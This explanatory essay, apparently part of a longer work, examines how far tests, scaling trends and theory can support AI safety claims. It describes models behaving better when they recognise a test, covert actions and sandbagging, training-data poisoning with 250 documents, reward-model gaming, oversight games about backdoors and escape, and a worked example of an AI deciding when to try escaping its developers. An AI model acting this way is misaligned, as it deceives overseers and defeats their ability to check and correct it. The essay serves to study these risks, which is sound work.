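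That is strong evidence about injuries. The distance is well above the 161 million miles in the table, and the difference is much larger than 20%. Waymo adjusted the comparison for where its cars drive and published its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also estimates, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles.

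The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest requirement. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks Waymo's incidents, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Counting one death in Waymo's record, whoever was at fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

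The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover ordinary streets in five urban areas. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo's cars still probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Many fatal crashes are worse versions of crashes that injure people, and Waymo's cars have far fewer of those. But this assumes that deaths fall along with injuries, which would be false if the cars had some rare fault that led only to very severe crashes. A few hundred million miles might not reveal such a fault.

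Waymo has changed its software along the way. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make a program. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again at zero miles. Counting the old miles in its favour means also assuming that the update did no serious harm, which someone has to check by other means. The same is true of a chatbot whose developer retrains it every few months.

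Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive enough test miles *before* release. Waymo's record does not contradict this, because most of the evidence came from carrying passengers. Waymo describes the data as a check after the fact and says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release software. Learning from use in this way is reasonable if early failures are few and limited, but it is a bad way to find out whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

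### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close each test came to failing. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer, even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in 1,000 for the first and one in a trillion for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to use these probabilities.

The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt makes the model behave in a given way. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If the behaviour is writing a specific text, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word-piece. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, a formula for how the largest of many random draws grows with the number of draws, to the highest elicitation probabilities. They use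 it to extrapolate to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the highest probability of failure among 10 prompts is one in 100 million, among 100 prompts one in 10 million, and among 1,000 prompts one in a million. The model has probably behaved perfectly in every test. But if the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a failure probability of one in 1,000, and the model will fail if people repeat that prompt often. The pattern cannot continue forever, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the forecast depends on the formula used to extrapolate.

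Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and they describe how the forecasts could go wrong and be improved. They did not check for each forecast whether the extreme-value formula fitted or whether the test prompts captured the extreme cases. They also did not estimate the forecasts' uncertainty, and their prompts were less natural than those users write.

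The main alternative to forecasting is to search for prompts that cause the behaviour. According to Jones and colleagues, this can mislead because a search may find a prompt so strange that no user would ever write it, or may miss a common one. Since forecasting and searching depend on different assumptions, using both is better than relying on either alone.

Such forecasts work only if danger increases gradually from one prompt to the next. A backdoor would not show up in the trend, because ordinary prompts do not trigger it. Finding it would take another method, such as the estimates that the Alignment Research Center hopes to make from a network's structure.

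Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. Developers could track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Using real prompts would reduce the problem of unnatural test prompts, but the results would come too late to inform the decision to release.

### When the system can recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate in tests is the same as in use. The two rates can differ even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. For most software, a mismatch arises because testers did not know how people would use the program, but a program can also respond to the test itself.

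In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Measuring the exhaust during normal driving revealed the excess, which repeating the official test would not have done.

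Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a language model may learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often have recognisable features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the model will find it. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. For OpenAI's o3 model, the training reduced the rate of covert actions across a range of tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer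 if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not.

The study could not rule out that at least part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests more often. The model's written reasoning is also an incomplete measure of evaluation awareness, because a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

A model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can have one failure rate in tests and another in use, and a clean run puts an upper bound only on the first. Running ten times as many tests that the model can recognise gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, but not in use.

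### Different aims, identical test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. It assumes three things:

1. Evaluators see only a finite range of a model's behaviour.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
3. Two different sets of aims lead to the same behaviour throughout that range but to different behaviour elsewhere.

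It follows that no test within that range can determine which aims the model has. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem shows that passing such tests could not rule out hidden aims, not that any real model has them.

In one simulation, an agent has to cross a small grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround a bridge in the test layouts, but they are present only half of the time in use. One agent steers away from the lava in every layout. Another counts the guardrails, takes the safe path if there are plenty, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48%. A standard calculation from the test results alone would have put the second agent's failure rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence.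 Its actual failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that limit.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, with about 3 billion weights, to give the label "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was in real use. With the exact wording from training, it chose the right label for every new prompt. Anyone who tested it only with the evaluation wording would have seen it answer "refuse" every time.

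When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, the model chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two thirds of the cases, and all but one of the 960 labels it did give were "refuse". So the model had mostly learned to react to a particular phrase rather than to distinguish being tested from being in use. Santos-Grueiro instead takes the low score as further evidence that test results reveal little about how a model works underneath. Testers have reason to vary their wording, since this can expose a crude trigger, but a more capable model might recognise a test however they phrased it.

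Disguising tests would help, because a model can behave differently in tests only if something it sees distinguishes them. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit of this kind in terms of information theory. A simpler version goes as follows. Suppose half of a large set of conversations are tests and half are real, and the best possible guesser, seeing only what the model sees, can tell which is which with accuracy *a*. Then

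failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + (2*a* − 1)

If the guesser can do no better than a coin flip, *a* is 50% and the last term disappears. If *a* is 51%, the last term is 2 percentage points, which may be acceptable when the failure is a rude answer but is enormous when it is a catastrophe. For example, 2% of real conversations might contain something that testers cannot fake, such as a reference to a news event that the model can verify. A model that misbehaved only in those conversations would pass every test. Three thousand clean tests would put its failure rate in use below about 2.1%, and a billion would lower that bound only to 2%.

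The value of *a* is also hard to know. Testers can measure how well people or current models tell tests from real conversations, but a better guesser may appear, possibly the model they are testing.

The best remedy is to make the tests resemble real use as closely as possible. Developers can replay real conversations to a new model, or examine a sample of its answers after release. These methods work well for ordinary questions and answers, but less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because its actions change what happens next and the developers have to simulate the consequences. Waymo's record does not have this problem, since its miles were real trips.

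### Does any test show alignment?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a much broader claim in an opinion article, Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He asks readers to compare two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell people the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, both rules fit every possible observation. The date has now passed, but a later one would work equally well in the argument, which runs roughly like this:

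1. People can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations.
2. Any evidence that researchers collect comes from a tiny part of them.
3. Infinitely many misaligned goals fit that evidence as well as aligned goals do.
4. So no research can show that a model is aligned before it is too late.

One objection is that this would also rule out learning from experience about anything else. The rule "bread nourishes people until next January and then poisons them" fits all the evidence about bread so far. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a similar example with the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before a certain future date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

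Arvan's own remedy runs into the same objection. He thinks people can make AI systems behave well enough only in the way they make one another behave, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But we believe these work because of experience. If infinitely many rival rules make experience worthless, then the police having deterred crime in the past gives us no reason to expect that they will in future.

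The step from 3 to 4 is mistaken because having many rival explanations does not make them likely. In proofs of generalisation bounds, the possible models are also numerous, but each gets a share of a limited total, so most get a tiny share. Reasonable people similarly give almost no weight to the rule that bread will turn poisonous, because they know of nothing in bread that keeps track of the date.

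Arvan is right that tests cannot make alignment certain. Clean tests can still show that some kinds of misalignment are much less likely, and how much less depends on whether there is reason to expect the model to change its behaviour later.

Unlike bread, a language model can take in evidence about whether anyone is watching. If its training rewards good behaviour only where developers can see it, then the rule "behave well when observed" earns as much reward as "behave well", and it doesn't need an arbitrary date for the behaviour to change. As Arvan points out, testers also cannot safely reproduce the moment when a model gains real power. That is when a system with hidden aims would have most to gain by changing its behaviour. Arvan's conclusion is too strong, but a more limited one holds up. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can recognise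 the tests and has a reason to behave differently outside them.

Managers face this problem too, since an employee may work hard only when the manager is in the room. They respond with surprise visits, records of finished work and references from people who saw the employee in other settings. They also know a good deal about what people generally want, because they are people themselves. Testers have no comparable experience with a new kind of AI system, although they may have some with closely related models.

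### What looking inside could add

A network's weights determine what it does on every input, and proofs about small networks already cover whole regions of inputs that nobody has tried. So interpretability research need not, in principle, fail for the same reason as testing, though Arvan thinks it does because it also relies on a tiny sample of situations. If researchers could show from the weights that nothing in a model responds to signs of a test, they would know something that no number of tests could show.

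Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, but weaker evidence is possible. Researchers can compare a model's internal activity in obvious tests with its activity in real conversations, and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. Then they can suppress this pattern and run the tests again. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on detecting the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is evidence against this explanation, provided the researchers found the right pattern and suppressed it. The model may have other ways to detect a test, so this is also a kind of test, though probably one that is harder to game.

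Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to good aims in general, and not just to good behaviour under particular conditions. Suppose researchers study cases where they already know the honest answer, and find a pattern that is active whenever the model answers honestly. To rely on that pattern when the model knows something they don't, they need another bridging premise, that the pattern still means the same thing. They can check this only in cases where they eventually learn the truth.

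## Predicting larger systems from smaller ones

Developers have to decide whether to train a larger model, and how to supervise it, before anyone can test it or look inside it. The claim "this training method will still work on stronger models" is about systems nobody has built. A generalisation bound can't support that claim, because it covers only new cases for the same model. People mostly rely on trends among existing models instead.

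A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements that predicts how a quantity changes with model size, data, computing power or the amount of optimisation. Suppose models with one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion weights have error rates of 8%, 4% and 2%. A simple scaling law would say that the error halves with every tenfold increase in size, which predicts 1% for a trillion weights. Scaling laws have predicted some properties of language models very well, but no theorem guarantees that the trends continue. A pattern can fail even after many confirmations, as Pólya's conjecture about prime factors did after holding for 906 million numbers.

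### When a rising score means worse answers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The score is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens to reward models.

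The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict the labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers could then optimise against a proxy and measure how the gold reward changed.

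One way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the system kept "A sponge" when choosing from 10 answers and a description of a tornado when choosing from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered by 30,000 answers, so the researchers averaged results over many prompts.

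They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a system has moved from the starting model. For each answer the optimised system gives, one works out how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the starting model was. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and it is zero if the two systems behave identically. For best-of-*n* selection it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. It behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues took its square root, *d*, as the distance from the starting model. The average gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, then fitted

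*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws counteract that improvement. The slope of this curve is α − 2β*d*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gain is back to zero at *d* = 5. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watched only the proxy couldn't tell that the true reward had peaked.

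Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. That successful prediction is much better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. But using 60 times as many answers increased *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the formula was extended less far than it sounds.

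The two coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one can estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size. But the researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million weights, which were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend. For reinforcement learning, the more common way to train against a reward model, a different formula fitted better:

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

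This formula can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

### What theory adds to the curve

A trend deserves more trust if someone can explain it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the rising part of Gao's curve from a simple model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution. Moving the average of a normal distribution by *m* standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least *m*²/2 nats. An optimiser limited to *K* nats can therefore improve the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations, which is proportional to *d*.

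The amount of data sets a second limit. If people made *M* comparisons to train the proxy, and each answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability *p*, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. Past a certain point, more optimisation is useless without more data.

To check how the gain depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. But log *M* without the square root did almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the experiment could not show which formula fits better. The choice matters for extrapolation. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the one without the root predicts about 18% more improvement at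 3 billion. The theorem limits only the rise and does not explain why the true reward later falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

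In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when over-optimisation must destroy the whole gain. They treat the proxy score as the true quality plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the proxy score is too high by a million points or more for one in a trillion of the starting model's answers. A model that gives such answers once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by about 100 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is under 0.002 nats, and its true quality has hardly changed. Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, but with errors like these, the penalty does not guarantee that a higher proxy score reflects better answers. If the errors followed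 a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, an error of a million points would effectively never occur, and a model could not raise its score this way.

That theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Another result comes closer to showing that optimising a proxy must fail. Suppose the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and people accept only answers whose proxy score is above a threshold. As they raise the threshold, the average quality of accepted answers eventually falls back to what it was without selection, because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising instead. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves no improvement in average quality, which may or may not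 cause anyone serious harm.

Applying either theorem requires knowledge of the most extreme errors, which ordinary samples rarely contain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, partly by searching for inputs with very high scores, and found mostly light tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, the theory would predict no decline like the one Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect they are not, because the answers a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. The theorems are sound, but nobody has established which of their premises hold for the reward models in use.

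### Supervising a stronger model

Developers hope to use trusted AI systems to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini".

The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten times as often as they lose. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers plotted these ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and fitted lines to them. They then used the lines to project how a Guard would do against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher.

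| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best available chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Projected success is generally even lower for larger capability gaps. Debate's higher figure of 51.7% is hardly better than no supervision, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

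These success rates are projected from fitted lines rather than observed, and the trends may not stay linear. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis. Once nearly every model can write a working backdoor, this advantage should stop growing. Engels and colleagues saw a trend level off in a simpler game, where players take turns counting and try to be the one to say "21". The weakest models were all about equally bad, then skill rose with general ability until models found the perfect strategy. A line fitted to the middle of that range would give wrong predictions for both the weakest and the strongest models.

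Engels and colleagues also told the models to play a deceptive role, and note that pretending to escape is very different from escaping. I would not read much into the exact percentages, but the differences between games are informative. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guards but made little difference to the Houdinis. If that pattern held in realistic settings, developers could choose forms of supervision in which gains in general ability help the supervisor more than the model being supervised.

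### Harmful documents in the training data

Anyone can publish text online, and some of it may end up in a model's training data. People had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of this data to plant a hidden behaviour. That would make the attack harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that, in the models they studied, the success of a poisoning attack did not depend on the share of training text that was harmful. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.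 If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 harmful documents.

The study tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, and 100 were too few at every model size. The number needed could therefore have grown up to 2.5-fold undetected, but not 20-fold. For this range of models and this harmless behaviour, the result refutes the assumption that the number grows in proportion to model size. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviours. A model with a trillion weights would be 77 times as large as the largest one in the study, a bigger jump than the whole range the study covered.

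A later paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), studied fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and found that the smallest number of harmful examples that had any effect appeared to depend on the training settings. It also found that, with the total number of examples fixed, the planted behaviour first became more common as the harmful share grew, and then less common. Someone who had measured only the lower shares would have wrongly predicted that the behaviour would keep becoming more common.

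A trend can also remain a power law while its exponent changes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share, but the exponent *a* changed during training and with model size. They also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of features. In one example, *a* is 0.6 when the two grow together and 1.33 when data are plentiful. Reducing the corrupted share a hundredfold would reduce the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second. An exponent measured in one regime could therefore be badly wrong in another.

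### Do failures become more random or more coherent?

Some of the worst predictions about advanced AI concern a system that consistently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A system that fails differently each time is also dangerous, but more in the way a faulty machine is. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

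In the study, models answered the same question many times, usually at least 30. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixing software bugs. A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and mostly variance if its wrong answers are scattered. The study defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

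The clearest result is that failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, a model's errors were more random in its longer attempts than in its shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

The effect of size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models' failures were less random on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining error was mostly random.

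Incoherence is easy to misread because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while variance itself falls. Suppose a small model has 60 units of error from bias and 40 from variance, and a large one has 10 and 20. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but the large model makes half as much random error. It also gives the right answer more consistently, which is presumably what one would want from a competent agent, whatever its goal.

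Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this for tasks with clear right answers and training objectives that match those answers. They acknowledge that consistent errors could come to dominate if the objective itself is wrong. In Gao's experiments, for example, the answers became worse on average because the system was good at raising a flawed score. The trend in coherence is therefore weak evidence about a model whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

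### When to trust an extrapolation

Researchers can find a formula that fits well if they try enough of them after seeing the data. They can test a formula fairly by fixing its prediction before seeing the results, as Gao and colleagues did. For claims about stronger systems, the prediction should be about larger models that weren't used in the fit. Gao and colleagues tested their prediction with more optimisation, not a larger model, so their result supports extrapolation only to more optimisation. Researchers could easily test Engels and colleagues' lines by publishing the success rates the lines imply for the next few models, then having those models play the games.

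It also helps if the trend appears in several model families, because models from one developer share data and training methods. Souly and colleagues saw that the number of documents mattered in the same way in Pythia, an existing model family, and when they fine-tuned models from Meta and OpenAI. The evidence that incoherence changes with model size is narrower, since much of it comes from the Qwen3 family.

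Knowing the mechanism behind a trend is valuable because it may show where the trend should stop. Aouad and colleagues' model implies that the gain from optimisation levels off when the preference data run out, and a curve fitted to the early rise would not show this. The suggested explanation for the near-constant number of documents is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. This is plausible, but there is no obvious reason why the two effects should cancel at every size.

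Even a trend that passes all these tests supports a prediction one step beyond the data much better than a prediction ten steps beyond. Developers could therefore increase model size in moderate steps and compare each new model with the forecast before building the next.

### Could a stronger system break the trend?

Gao and colleagues warned about their own result. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and wrote that their scaling laws may break down when models can. The worry applies to most of the trends in this section, and the argument goes roughly like this:

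1. Every measurement so far comes from systems that could not reliably defeat oversight.
2. A system that could do so would have options that none of the others had, such as deceiving whoever scores it.
3. How it behaves would depend on whether it takes those options.
4. So the trend among weaker systems is poor evidence about it.

The usual reply is that such a system's abilities will first exist in weaker forms, which researchers can study. Some evidence supports this. The coefficients in Gao's curves changed smoothly over a thousandfold range of proxy sizes. A language model five times as large as another over-optimised no more than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In Engels and colleagues' games, straight lines described the players' ratings fairly well. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied evaluation awareness in o3 while it was still partial, and changed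 the model's behaviour by altering its reasoning.

Some evidence also points to abrupt changes. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then began to improve with more. They also cite earlier work on reinforcement learning that found sudden shifts in behaviour in some settings as models became more capable.

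I think the reply is fairly good for abilities and much weaker for behaviour. Suppose a system wants to escape its developers' control, values success at 1 point, and loses 4 points if they catch it. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. As models improve, that chance might rise smoothly from 1% to 30% to 79% without anyone seeing an attempt. At 81%, the system would try at the first opportunity.

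Researchers would foresee the danger only if they measured models' chance of success instead of waiting for models to make attempts. They can instruct models to try, as Engels and colleagues did, and plot how often the models succeed. The bridging premise is then that models do their best when asked. A model with a reason to hide its abilities might deliberately perform poorly, which would make the curve understate the danger. Researchers can partly test for this by training a model directly on the task and checking whether its score suddenly improves.

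The trends published so far neither show that a break will happen nor rule one out. A forecast that stayed accurate past the point where models begin to defeat their supervisors would be strong evidence against a break. That evidence would have to come from small, contained settings, because a failure in real use might be impossible to correct.

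## Claims that can be neither proved nor tested

A safety claim can fall outside both proof and testing for four common reasons:

- The key word has no agreed meaning, as in "the model is aligned".
- The claim is about what people ought to value, as in "these are the right values to give it".
- The event happens only once, or its failure would leave nobody to learn from it, as in "we will keep control of superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).
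- The claim is about inner experience, which behaviour may not reveal, as in "the model suffers".

People can usually get something provable or testable out of such a claim, but part of the original is left over.

### "The model is aligned"

An aligned AI system, roughly speaking, does what people want. This could mean following their instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, a distinction cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). These can conflict. If a gambler asks an assistant to bet his savings on a horse, placing the bet follows his instructions but probably doesn't serve his interests. Whether the assistant is aligned therefore depends on which of the five someone means.

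People also disagree about whether to judge a system by its aims or its results. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, to the delight of its users. If transformers later cause serious harm, someone who judges by results could call the system misaligned in hindsight. Almost any harm can later be called unintended, so the charge is very hard to refute. Großmann's remedy comes from negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Evaluators should likewise set the target before they see the outcome, much as Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory.

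Once someone specifies what the model should be aligned with, "the model is aligned" could become a claim that testers can check, such as "in 3,000 randomly drawn conversations, the assistant never did anything the customer had forbidden". This narrower claim leaves out harm to other people and anything customers forgot to forbid, so a developer whose model passes should report that result and not call the model "aligned".

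Großmann's larger argument has four steps:

1. Human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so they don't provide a fixed target.
2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation.
3. Even if every system meets its target, many of them together can do harm.
4. So society should prepare for harm from AI now, without waiting for someone to solve alignment.

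The case against guarantees relies partly on the worst-case theorems of Agarwal, Yao and others, which don't rule out proofs about particular systems. Großmann accepts this and says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, so calling alignment "not solvable" is too strong. Engineers have made flying very safe without a guarantee that covers every situation. Großmann answers that rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. That is a reason to demand a very low failure rate, but it doesn't show that nobody can achieve one.

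The claim about many systems together is easier to test. Großmann reports a study by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that nobody had shown the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that a test of one agent also covers a team.

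### "These are the right values to give it"

A survey could show that 80% of people approve of a rule, but whether their approval makes the rule right is another value judgement. People can still state some values and work out what follows from them.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to always keep users' secrets and always warn people in danger. If a user confides a plan to poison a colleague, no response satisfies both rules. This proves that the company must change a rule or decide which has priority. It doesn't show which choice is right, but people who dislike a consequence of their values have a reason to reconsider them.

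Logic can also expose problems in a method for choosing values. Suppose the company lets a majority decide which of three values should come first, and three people rank them as follows:

| Person | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | honesty | kindness | obedience |
| Ben | kindness | obedience | honesty |
| Carla | obedience | honesty | kindness |

Two of the three prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to obedience, and two prefer obedience to honesty. Whichever value the company puts first, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Großmann cites later work that uses related theorems to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Such theorems show that people have to give up at least one requirement, though some choices can still be better than others.

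Some philosophers would therefore look for a fair process instead of the right values. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that people would then have to define "fair". They would, but people often agree on a process more easily than on its results, as voters do when they accept an election they lost.

Many disputes about values also contain a factual question. Großmann gives the example of researchers who removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a language system but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They could measure whether the first association was gone, but judging whether it was a harmful stereotype depended partly on values.

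### "We will keep control of superintelligence"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of the view that people will get only one chance at this. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he does not call alignment impossible. He thinks people could solve it if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. But he expects them to have to succeed on the "first critical try". The reasoning, which he and Nate Soares develop in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is roughly:

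1. Some AI system will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried.
2. If it tries, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on systems that could not win.
4. So the methods must work the first time in conditions where nobody has tested them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, doubt that there will be such a sharp line. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and fix them.

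A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between conditions where people can learn from failures and conditions where "failure kills the observer". This is right, since even a gradual path has a first point at which failure would be fatal. But gradual progress still helps, because if the last system that couldn't overpower humanity is almost the same as the first that could, tests of the earlier one are good evidence about the later one, except for behaviour that depends on the chance of success.

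Space missions provide examples for both sides. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, a probe that stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The first attempt to land people on the Moon, however, succeeded. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that people succeed at such first attempts by working beforehand in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one. He adds that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over, and learn from that.

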